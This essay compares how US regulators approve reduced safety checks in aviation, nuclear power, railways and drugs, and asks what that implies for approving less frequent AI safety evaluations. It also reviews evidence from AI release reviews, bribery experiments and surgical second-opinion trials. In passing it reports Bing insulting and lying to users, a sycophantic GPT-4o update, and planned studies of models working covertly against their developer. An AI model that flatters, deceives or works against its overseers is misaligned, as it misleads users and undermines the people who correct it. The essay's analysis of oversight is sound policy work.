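No AI developer has to ask an outsider before it tests less, but in the United States, airlines, nuclear plant operators, railways and drug makers have all needed a regulator's consent to do some safety checks less often or drop them.

### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific Ocean off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that helps keep a plane level. A motor tilts the stabilizer by turning a long screw, called a jackscrew, inside a nut. On this plane the threads inside the nut had worn so thin that they sheared off.

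Alaska Airlines relied on two routine tasks to prevent this. Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow the wear, and measured how loosely it sat in the nut to see how far the threads had worn. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, traced the history of both tasks in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

| Year | Greasing | Wear check |
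|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Every 700 flight hours | Every 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | Every 500 flight hours | No change recorded |
| 1988 | Every 1,000 flight hours | Every 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | Every 1,200 flight hours | Unchanged |
| 1994 | Every 1,600 flight hours | Unchanged |
| 1996 | Every 8 months (about 2,550 flight hours) | Every 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |
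| 2000, after the crash | Every 650 flight hours | Every 2,000 flight hours |

Under a programme dating from 1995, Alaska Airlines needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to lengthen the interval between periodic checks by more than 10%. It could make smaller increases without approval, as long as it could show the FAA its data on request. Because the 10% applied to the current interval, the airline could in principle have made several small increases without approval. In 1996 it had to ask, because it wanted to extend the interval between major services, known as C checks, from 13 months to 15, an increase of about 15%.

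Mechanics did the wear check at every second C check, so the request also extended the wear check interval from 26 months to 30. Alaska supported the request with maintenance records from five planes in a fleet of just over 40. From these records it identified two greasing jobs on other parts that could not wait 15 months and gave them shorter intervals. It did not consider the wear check separately. The FAA approved the extension about a month later, without an analysis of how it would affect the jackscrew.

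Threads wear with hours flown, and Alaska's planes were flying more hours each month than before. The extension therefore increased the interval by 15% in months but by about half in flight hours. The manufacturer recommended a wear check every 30 months or roughly 7,000 flight hours, whichever came first, but Alaska was the only US airline with no limit in flight hours. An AI evaluation schedule based only on the calendar also fails to account for increased use.

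The FAA's inspector for Alaska Airlines accepted the longer greasing interval in 1996 because the manufacturer had recently raised its own recommendation to 3,600 flight hours. The manufacturer had originally specified 300 to 350 hours, and later 600 to 900. The NTSB wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (2003) to the FAA that the new figure had been set without considering the original recommendation, and that the manufacturer's design engineers had not known of the change. The FAA official who chaired the review testified that reliability data supported the longer interval, but that the reviewers had not analysed each task separately. Investigators could not determine what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for its increases in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

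The plane that crashed had its last wear check in September 1997. Mechanics first measured 0.040 inches of looseness, the permitted maximum, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later, another shift repeated the measurement five times, got 0.033 inches and cancelled the replacement. The next check was due in March 2000, but the plane crashed about two months before then, nearly 9,000 flight hours after the last check. If Alaska had followed the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, mechanics would have checked the jackscrew again at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

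The NTSB blamed the worn threads on insufficient greasing. It found that the two extended intervals and the FAA's approval of them had contributed to the accident. Carol Carmody, the board's acting chairwoman, said the FAA had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002).

The quality of the work mattered as well as its frequency. Boeing, which had taken over the plane's manufacturer, estimated that greasing the jackscrew properly took about 4.5 hours of labour, but the mechanic who last did it on this plane thought it took about one. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the nut. The long greasing interval meant that one poor job left the threads unprotected for longer, and the long interval between wear checks gave mechanics fewer chances to notice the damage. An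 approver that considers two cuts separately can miss such interactions. For example, an AI developer might ask in March to test less often and in June to use weaker elicitation, and each request could look harmless alone.

The FAA could have refused to extend the C check interval, but its approval offered little protection because it accepted evidence about a whole package of tasks as evidence for each one. The NTSB was also concerned that Alaska Airlines and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of significant maintenance history for the jackscrew as a reason to check it less often. It warned that such a lack does not justify a longer interval for a critical task. Similarly, four rounds of AI tests that find no problems are a poor reason to skip the fifth unless the developer can show that the tests would have detected a problem if there were one.

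The NTSB recommended that airlines give the FAA technical data on each critical task before changing how often it is done. Airlines would also need written approval from their FAA inspector and the agreement of the FAA office that certifies aircraft. Whoever approves less frequent AI safety evaluations could similarly ask for separate evidence on each area of risk.

The NTSB also recommended wear checks frequent enough to give at least two chances of catching excessive wear before it became catastrophic. Engineers could estimate the necessary interval because they expected the threads to lose about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours. Even so, grit had made one jackscrew at Hawaiian Airlines wear about 15 times as fast, and the NTSB doubted that the FAA's new limit of 2,000 hours was short enough. This recommendation would be harder to copy for AI, because developers have no expected rate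 at which dangerous abilities appear and no record of the worst case.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers do part of the certification work on new aircraft under a programme mandated by Congress, according to Good Morning America. Some Boeing employees act as FAA representatives while Boeing pays their salaries. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a failed sensor triggered the plane's automatic flight-control software.

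A House Transportation Committee investigation found that one of these representatives had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed them on to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported. The committee was also concerned that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees in this role, according to CBS News. Boeing had a strong financial interest in avoiding a simulator training requirement for pilots. If the new software had led regulators to impose one, Boeing could have owed one customer, Southwest Airlines, up to $400 million.

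A House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

The 737 MAX case concerned the approval of a design, not a reduction in checks. But the same reasons could lead a body that approves less frequent AI evaluations and is short of experts to delegate its work to the developer's staff, and lead those staff to keep concerns inside the company.

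### Test intervals at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have pumps and valves that stand idle until an emergency. Staff test them regularly because an idle pump can break without anyone noticing. A plant used to need a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change how often it runs one of these tests. It can now make most of these changes itself under NEI 04-10, a method the NRC has approved to replace individual requests.

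The method is possible because engineers can estimate how much risk a longer interval adds. Suppose an idle pump breaks *λ* times a year on average, and staff test it every *T* years. Each fault goes unnoticed for about *T*/2 years on average, so the pump is out of order for a fraction *λT*/2 of the time. If it breaks once in 50 years and staff test it every three months, it is out of order 0.25% of the time. Testing it every six months doubles this to 0.5%.

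The plant then uses a model of possible accidents to estimate how that extra 0.25% affects safety. Suppose an emergency that requires the pump happens once in 1,000 years, and the plant's other safeguards would fail in one in ten of those emergencies. The longer interval would then add one case of reactor core damage every four million years (0.0025 × 0.001 × 0.1 per year).

A single change must add less than one case of core damage in a million years, and less than one large early release of radioactivity in ten million years. All of a plant's changes together may add up to ten times as much. NRC staff noted, when they reviewed a proposed version of the programme, that the plant has to include in these figures accidents that begin inside the plant, have outside causes or happen during shutdowns.

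Even if a change meets these limits, a panel of the plant's own specialists reviews it and can reject it or have the plant introduce it in stages. One reason for this review is that the model may leave out something important. The NRC's staff pointed out that plants had made some of their earlier commitments to preserve safety margins or to allow for uncertainty in the model. The NRC also wrote in a review plan that risk analysis should inform its decisions but not determine them. After a change, the plant monitors the equipment's performance and may shorten the interval again if the results are poor.

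A plant needs the NRC's approval to join the programme and is not allowed to change the method. The owner of Three Mile Island's Unit 1 applied in March 2010 and sent further information in July and September before the NRC amended the unit's licence. By early 2022 every operating US reactor had joined.

A later dispute was over how much freedom plants had gained to make these changes. The NRC had cited a violation over how plants made them, and if the finding had stood, 270 changes would have needed an additional internal review. The NRC reversed the finding after months of deliberation. NEI, the industry's trade body, whose members stood to save money, welcomed the decision and argued that the extra paperwork would have done little for safety.

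The panel gives the programme little independence, since its members work for the plant. The programme relies instead on a method that the plant cannot alter and on equipment, such as pumps, that changes little from year to year and whose failures staff can count.

An AI approver could copy the fixed method but not the absolute limits. Doubling the test interval *T* doubles the time a pump spends broken, whatever its failure rate *λ*, but an approver must know *λ* to tell whether the result is below one in a million. For dangerous abilities in AI, the equivalent rate is unknown and probably changes with every generation of models, so an approver can compare two schedules but cannot calculate how much risk the less frequent one adds.

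### Automated track inspections

US railways must inspect their busier tracks by eye twice a week, under rules that date from 1971. Inspectors walk along the track or ride slowly over it. Railways can also measure the track's shape automatically as often as they like, with lasers and sensors mounted on a train, but they need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to inspect by eye less often. The FRA can grant one if it is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety".

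BNSF, a large freight railway, asked for its first waiver in 2018. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) agreed to a trial on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming, and the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to that decision. The FRA found that the automated inspection system identified 200 defects for every one that inspectors saw. In January 2021 it turned down BNSF's request to use the system across its whole network but added the route between Chicago and Los Angeles. It said BNSF could ask for more routes if the system worked well on these.

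BNSF asked for another 4,717 miles in June 2021. This time the FRA refused, because it wanted to wait for an advisory committee that was working on national rules. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that the FRA had barely given a reason for refusing. The judges called the earlier waiver an apparent "unqualified success" and gave the agency 100 days to decide again.

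The FRA refused again in June 2023 and explained its reasons at greater length. It argued that a national approach was better, that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, and that BNSF's results so far did not justify one. It also pointed out that the automated system could not directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties or switches. This objection was serious because a system that finds 200 times as many defects of one kind may still miss other kinds completely. An AI developer that replaced laboratory studies with an automated question set would create a similar problem, even if the set contained many more questions.

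The advisory committee's work on track inspection ended in March 2024 without agreement. Three months later, in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ordered the FRA to expand the waiver. The court held that the FRA had used the wrong standard, since the law required the change to be consistent with safety, not to improve it. The court also found that the FRA had failed to explain why it now gave weight to limitations it had considered and accepted in 2021. The majority read the conditions in the 2021 waiver as a promise that BNSF could expand if it met them.

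Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but disagreed that the FRA had promised anything. In his view, meeting the conditions allowed BNSF to apply again, and the FRA still had to judge each application on its merits. He objected that the majority had ordered the expansion without proper regard for the agency's safety expertise.

An AI approver that announced a standard of evidence in advance could face the same dispute. It would need to state whether meeting the standard entitled a developer to less frequent evaluations or only to a decision. It would also need to give reasons for every refusal, since a court that finds the reasons inadequate may impose the reduction itself.

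As well as BNSF, the FRA refused Union Pacific and, in 2022, Norfolk Southern, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. It also let the waivers of two commuter railways expire in 2022 without deciding whether to renew them. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* accused the agency of missing its own deadlines and giving in to the unions. The approvals came in 2018, January 2021 and 2025, with the refusals in between. This timing fits changes of administration in Washington at least as well as changes in the evidence.

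The most recent approval followed an April 2025 request from the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) received 34 public comments, including objections from unions whose members inspect the tracks. Those members know the work first-hand, although their jobs may also depend on it. On 5 December 2025, the FRA granted part of the request and opened the waiver to all railways (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025).

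| | What the railways asked for | What the FRA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections by eye | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated inspections | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to act on the more serious defects | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Time to act on other defects | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Return to twice-weekly inspections if there are too many defects | After two months over the limit | From the next inspection week |

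The limits are two defects per 100 miles tested, and 0.1 per 100 miles for the more serious kind. The FRA anticipated that a railway could cheat by imposing a temporary speed limit just before an automated inspection. Slower trains can safely use rougher track, so the inspection would record fewer defects, and the railway could then lift the limit without repairing anything. The FRA prohibited this and may run its own inspection vehicles over the same tracks to compare results.

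The FRA also wanted better evidence than its earlier trials had produced. Several railways in those trials never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show whether doing so was safe. The new waiver requires each railway to report how much it has reduced visual inspections.

In 2026, the waiver's first year, a railway could therefore halve its visual inspections but not cut them to twice a month. The FRA planned to consider a further reduction after that year. The waiver expires in December 2030, and the FRA can pause or withdraw it sooner.

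The railway's approval to test less often has force because it can end automatically. The railway learns its number of defects per 100 miles every month, and a bad result restores the old schedule within days. AI developers have no equivalent measure. The number of dangerous abilities found per round of testing would be a poor substitute because it also falls when the tests get worse. An approver could use the share of deliberately planted abilities that testers find, but the developer would have to keep planting new ones as its models changed.

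### Dropping a quality test for a medicine

A drug company's approved application includes a specification, which lists the tests the drug must pass and the acceptable results. To change the specification, the company must follow 21 CFR 314.70, a section of US federal regulations titled *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. The procedure depends on how much the change could harm the drug's quality.

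| Change | When the company may sell drugs made under it |
|---|---|
| Dropping a test from the specification, in most cases | After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves |
| Dropping a test or relaxing a limit to comply with an official drug standard that is consistent with FDA requirements | 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects |
| Adding a test that gives more assurance of quality | As soon as the FDA receives the application |
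| Dropping an alternative method of analysis | Without applying; the company describes the change in its next annual report |

A company that wants to stop testing its tablets for an impurity must get FDA approval before it sells tablets made without that test. Its application has to describe the change, the products and factories affected, the studies it ran and the data from them. If the company wants to add a test for another impurity instead, it can start selling tablets made under the new procedure as soon as it sends in the application, though the FDA can order it to stop if it later rejects the change.

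Since 1985, the FDA has required approval before companies make changes with significant potential to affect safety or effectiveness, but only notification of lesser changes. The FDA (2004) kept this approach when it revised the rule, and required companies to assess the effects of every manufacturing change.

The effect of the FDA's silence depends on the risk. A company that asks to drop an ordinary test must keep the test if the FDA does not respond, but it can go ahead with a change that follows an official standard if it hears nothing within 30 days. An AI approver's silence could likewise count as refusal for most cuts to testing but as consent for changes that bring a developer into line with a recognised industry standard. Someone would first have to write a standard strict enough to justify this.

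A company can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for proving that a certain type of change is harmless. The plan sets out the studies and the results required. Once the FDA has approved it, the company may only need to notify the agency of later changes of that type. A company can request a faster decision for public health reasons or if delay would cause it extraordinary hardship.

The regulation gives the FDA considerable leverage over companies, because they cannot sell a drug made under an unapproved change. The FDA does not have to prove that the change is dangerous, and the company bears the cost of any delay. The regulation alone does not show how often the FDA refuses to let a company drop a test, or how thoroughly it checks the data.

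The rule also depends on the drug staying the same. A specification written this year will still describe the product in five years, so a dropped test is easy to notice. AI developers replace their models within months, so a developer could drop a test when it launched a new model and argue that the new model had never had that test. A baseline covering a whole class of models would prevent this, because each new model would inherit the tests.

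A ban on sales would also protect the public less in AI than in medicine. An untested batch of tablets does no harm while it stays in the warehouse, but an AI model can be dangerous before release, when only the developer's staff use it. A rule modelled on the FDA's would therefore have to restrict internal use as well as sales.

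## Evidence on whether needing approval changes decisions

No AI developer needs outside approval to run safety evaluations less often, so the closest evidence on the effects of requiring it comes from reviews of AI releases and from studies of bribery and surgery.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Counting refusals can understate an approver's effect on decisions, because managers who expect a refusal may never file the request.

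Suppose AI developers plan 100 cuts in testing over a few years. They drop 30 because they expect the approver to refuse, and submit the other 70 for approval. The approver refuses five of the 70, or 7%, which makes the approval requirement look like a formality. Yet only 65 of the 100 planned cuts take effect, so the requirement has reduced cuts by 35%.

An approver that deters nobody could have the same refusal rate. So could one that developers avoid by testing less without telling it.

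| What developers do | Dropped before filing | Made without filing | Filed | Refused | Refusal rate | Fall in cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop requests they expect to lose | 30 | 0 | 70 | 5 | 7% | 35% |
| File everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 7% | 7% |
| Hide some cuts | 0 | 30 | 70 | 5 | 7% | 5% |

Suppose developers drop a share *d* of their planned cuts and hide a share *h* from the approver, which refuses a share *r* of the requests it receives. Cuts then fall by *d* + *r*(1 − *d* − *h*), so the refusal rate *r* alone doesn't measure how much the approval requirement reduces cuts.

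A high refusal rate is also hard to interpret. For example, the US railway regulator's refusals may have been based as much on politics as on evidence.

Even a real 35% fall would not prove that the rule made anyone safer. The rule worked as intended if most of the 30 abandoned cuts were attempts to meet a launch date, but it mainly kept outdated tests going if most were sound changes that nobody had time to document.

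### Telling deterrence from rubber-stamping

The most useful measure would be how much testing each developer did, including the number of rounds, the models tested and the working days testers had. If testing declined less after the rule began than before, the number of requests the approver had refused would matter little. These figures would also reveal hidden cuts, provided the records were not falsified.

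Testing can also change for other reasons, such as a new law or a faster release schedule. Ideally, the rule would apply to some developers before others, in random order, so that researchers could compare them. But there are few developers to compare. If three of six started a year early, there would be 20 ways to choose the three, so even if the rule had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three made fewer cuts than any of the others.

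Researchers could get more comparisons by introducing the rule one risk area at a time. Six developers with four areas each would give 24 cases. However, a developer that needed consent to reduce biology tests but not cyberattack tests might cut the cyberattack tests instead, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

A log of planned cuts would measure deterrence more directly. Managers would record each idea when they first discussed it, and an evaluator working inside the company could later see which ideas they had abandoned and why. But managers might stop writing ideas down.

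An oversight body could test whether the approver scrutinises requests by mixing some deliberately flawed ones in with the real ones. One might count ten variations on one model as ten independent tests, which an approver that read its files properly would notice. The regulator that let Alaska Airlines lengthen its maintenance interval before the Flight 261 crash would probably have failed such a test, since it approved the change without analysing the effect on the jackscrew. With only a handful of real requests a year, though, the approver might soon learn to recognise the false ones.

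Nobody has collected data of this kind on AI developers. There are only individual cases, most of them about releasing models, and several are disputed.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The longest-running example is a joint review board that Microsoft and OpenAI created in 2021 for new models. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, described it in a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The board reviewed models that passed agreed capability thresholds before their first release or their use in another product. Staff at the two companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. By the time of the statement, the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own later safety review of each product.

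The board was not independent, because both companies stood to gain from a launch. When Microsoft described the board, it did not explain what would happen if the board objected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board's review, rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example was a 2022 test in India of a new version of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft began the test without the board's approval. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

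Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That is compatible with Shaw's denial but does not rule out a later test with a newer model.

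A later investigation contradicted Shaw. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, bypassing the joint board and going against OpenAI's advice. The magazine drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

If this account is right, the board failed because one of its members did not ask for approval. A list of the board's 2022 decisions would not have revealed the failure, since no request was made. The public learned of it about two years later from a former employee who had heard about it second-hand.

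### Disputed claims about what the board had approved

A review board can also lose its effect if executives misreport its decisions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes an episode from the winter of 2022. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one of them. Altman also had not told the directors about the test in India.

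When Toner discussed her concerns publicly in May 2024, OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues and cited an independent review of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024). The review had concluded that the directors did not dismiss him over product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's statements to investors and customers. This finding addresses the directors' motives but not whether Altman had told them the truth about the three enhancements.

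A similar allegation came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

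Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim about what was probably the same episode. He alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed Molo's account was true and did not confirm it.

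The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety board. Murati's testimony deserves more weight than Molo's contention because she was describing, under oath, a conversation she had taken part in.

These accounts reflect poorly on the board, but they do not show that it approved releases automatically. If Toner was right, two of the three enhancements lacked the board's approval when Altman described them as approved. The board may have refused them or may not have finished reviewing them. The review may also have improved models before the board voted, since staff who have to document a risk for a meeting have a reason to fix it first. Neither Kokotajlo's impression that the board rarely slowed anything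 down nor a refusal rate would capture this effect.

OpenAI's directors had more power than the joint board, but when they dismissed Altman, they could not keep him out. At one meeting after the dismissal, executives gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the directors reversed their decision within days. Natasha McCauley, who had voted for the dismissal, later testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The power to refuse a cut in testing is less drastic and may be easier to use, because refusing a longer test interval is unlikely to make a whole company threaten to resign.

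### Warnings that developers could overrule

The cases in which someone could only advise are easier to follow, because the advice and the decision are both on record.

Techyes, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft against adding an unreleased version of GPT-4 to Bing too soon. OpenAI thought reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange replies might take time. Microsoft launched it in February 2023 anyway. Within days, users found that it could insult them, lie and sulk, and Microsoft limited its responses. By Shaw's account, a predecessor of the joint board had approved this technology, so requiring approval did not guarantee a good launch either.

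In spring 2024, OpenAI scheduled the launch of GPT-4o, the next model to power ChatGPT, for May. Three people told reporters that some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet the date, according to an article carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers can still find problems in these conditions, but their colleagues have already made plans on the assumption that they won't.

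The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong, reports that automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

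With a veto, those testers could have kept the old version in place while someone investigated. It is less certain that they would have used it. "Slightly off" is a mild complaint, and a tester who would mention such a feeling in a comment may keep quiet if he has to justify stopping a launch. An outside approver who saw only the test results would probably have approved the update. Testers with a veto might also have blocked many harmless updates on equally vague grounds, and nobody would have known which ones were harmless.

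OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The company acted after millions of people had used the model and many had complained, not on the testers' warning alone.

### Government review of a model in 2026

The strongest recent sign that outside review can change a developer's decision comes from the US government. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI, for security reasons, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

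Altman had opposed this kind of control a few weeks earlier, when he urged lawmakers to reject approvals before release and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). In July, however, he told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" to the model during the review, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. He said that when government testers reported a finding, OpenAI would either fix the problem or argue that the model was behaving well. He called the process productive and praised the testers' technical ability.

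This is better evidence than a general promise to listen, because a chief executive who disliked approvals said one had changed his product. But Altman did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government's testers found serious dangers or asked for small adjustments. OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway. Altman also had a reason to be polite about the officials, because OpenAI expected to bring its next model to them.

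The review does not separate the effect of approval from the effect of testing, because officials both examined the model and influenced who could have it. If OpenAI fixed the problems because they were real, government testers with no say over the release might have achieved as much, but if it fixed them because customers were waiting, the power to withhold access mattered. A dated list of findings, fixes and permissions would help show which reason applied, especially if it showed OpenAI first rejecting a finding and then accepting it when access was at stake.

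In a separate case, OpenAI widened its internal monitoring in 2026 after an outside review by METR.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often outside review changes an AI developer's decisions. Several outside assessments began inside OpenAI in November 2026, and some could supply material for such a study. Apollo Research, for example, plans to publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against the company, according to Mowshowitz. These reports can show what an assessor found, but determining whether a finding changed a decision would also require a record of what OpenAI's managers had intended to do beforehand.

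### The two-person rule in bribery games

In laboratory experiments, economists have tested a simpler form of approval, the two-person rule (also called the four-eyes principle), which requires at least two people to approve a decision. Horten explains in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* that the usual argument for the rule is that bribing two people is harder than bribing one. If two officials decided independently and each had a 30% chance of accepting a given bribe, both would accept it 9% of the time.

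The calculation fails if the two influence each other. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses the rule as one of six examples of anti-corruption practices that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. Horten also cites real cases of someone bribing a whole group of decision-makers.

In a typical bribery game, one participant plays a firm and another plays an official. The firm can offer the official money, and the official can keep it and favour the firm, which harms other people. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had pairs make decisions together in a standard version of this game and found that the two-person rule increased corrupt behaviour, contrary to the prediction of a simple theoretical model. Schikora also analysed the messages the pairs exchanged while deciding. Arguments about making money dominated these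 discussions and crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the effect of requiring two people, rather than one, on the side offering the bribe. The instructions used neutral language so that the word "bribe" would not itself make participants behave better. Requiring two people made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since an approver would deal with the same few developers repeatedly. However, repeated contact can also help people learn to cheat together.

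A related experiment by Weisel and Shalvi, *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), shows how much two people's incentives matter. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid best. The second player could create a match by lying. Honest players would match about 17% of the time.

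| Who gained from a match | Share of rolls reported as a match |
|---|---|
| Nobody lied (expected by chance) | 17% |
| One person rolled twice, alone | About 55% |
| Only the other player gained from a lie | About 42% |
| Both players gained equally | About 82% |

People lied more with a partner who shared the profit than alone. A company board that approves its managers' plan to run safety evaluations less often is in a similar position to that partner. A second signature from someone with the same interests may mostly make the first person feel better about the decision.

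The 42% figure is a reason for caution about more independent approvers, because even players who gained nothing from a lie often told one to help the other player. An approver that earned the same fee whatever it decided might still want to help a developer's staff if it met them every month. The auditors in the Gujarat trial did become more honest when the source of their pay changed, but the trial also included checks on a sample of their readings.

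These games have little in common with a real request to reduce testing. The players risked small sums and had little reason to think about catastrophes. They also knew their choices were selfish, whereas a developer may sincerely believe that half-yearly tests are enough. The experiments mainly show that adding a second person does not automatically provide a check. They are weaker evidence of how often a well-informed approver with no stake in the launch would refuse.

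### Second opinions before surgery

Surgery is a closer match in some ways, because a surgeon who recommends an operation is an expert, may earn money from it and usually believes it is right. Starting in the 1970s, some American health plans required patients to see another doctor before having non-emergency surgery.

*Effects of Screening by Consultants on Recommended Elective Surgical Procedures* (McCarthy and Widmer, 1974) examined an early second-opinion programme in New York. Consultants did not confirm the need for surgery in about 24% of the 1,356 patients. The share was about 18% among patients who were required to get a second opinion and 30% among those who chose to.

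Patients who volunteer for a second opinion probably have more doubts about the first one, so consultants see a larger share of doubtful cases. The comparison therefore does not show that the voluntary programme was stricter. Under an approval rule for AI, the approver would see a smaller share of doubtful cases if developers held back their weakest requests. In both situations, the refusal rate depends heavily on which cases reach the approver.

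The figures also leave out operations that surgeons no longer recommended because another doctor would be checking, which health researchers call the sentinel effect. But a consultant's disagreement did not always prevent surgery, because the patient could still choose to have it.

A later trial avoided these problems by counting operations instead of disagreements. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections in Latin America* (Althabe, Belizán and colleagues, 2004) describes the trial, which covered 149,276 births at 34 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. The researchers matched similar hospitals in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to require a second opinion before any non-emergency caesarean. The doctor in charge had to consult a colleague who was at least as well qualified, and the two followed written guidelines, but the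 doctor in charge still made the final decision.

Caesarean rates fell by 7.3% relative to hospitals without the rule. The 95% confidence interval was 0.2% to 14.5%, so the effect was probably real but could have been close to zero. Most of the reduction came from caesareans that doctors decided on during labour, which fell by 12.6%. The researchers found no sign that mothers or babies were worse off.

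The researchers compared whole hospitals, so their results reflect both caesareans that doctors never proposed and those they reconsidered after talking to a colleague. The researchers could not tell how much each contributed, or how much the written guidelines had helped. Still, the trial suggests that compulsory consultation among colleagues who respect each other can change some decisions while leaving most unchanged.

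Requiring consent might have changed more decisions, because doctors could ignore a second opinion they disagreed with, as AI developers can ignore their advisers, but could not have ignored a refusal. An approver from outside the hospital might also have been stricter than a colleague, but would have known less about the patient. Doctors who needed permission might also have reclassified more operations as emergencies, just as developers could describe an inconvenient test as dangerous.

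The Latin American trial also shows how hard it would be to measure a modest effect in AI. The trial covered nearly 150,000 births and only just detected a fall of 7.3%. If six developers each planned five cuts a year, a rule with the same effect would prevent about two of the 30. Nobody could distinguish that from ordinary variation between years, even if one of the two prevented cuts would have delayed the discovery of a dangerous ability by months.
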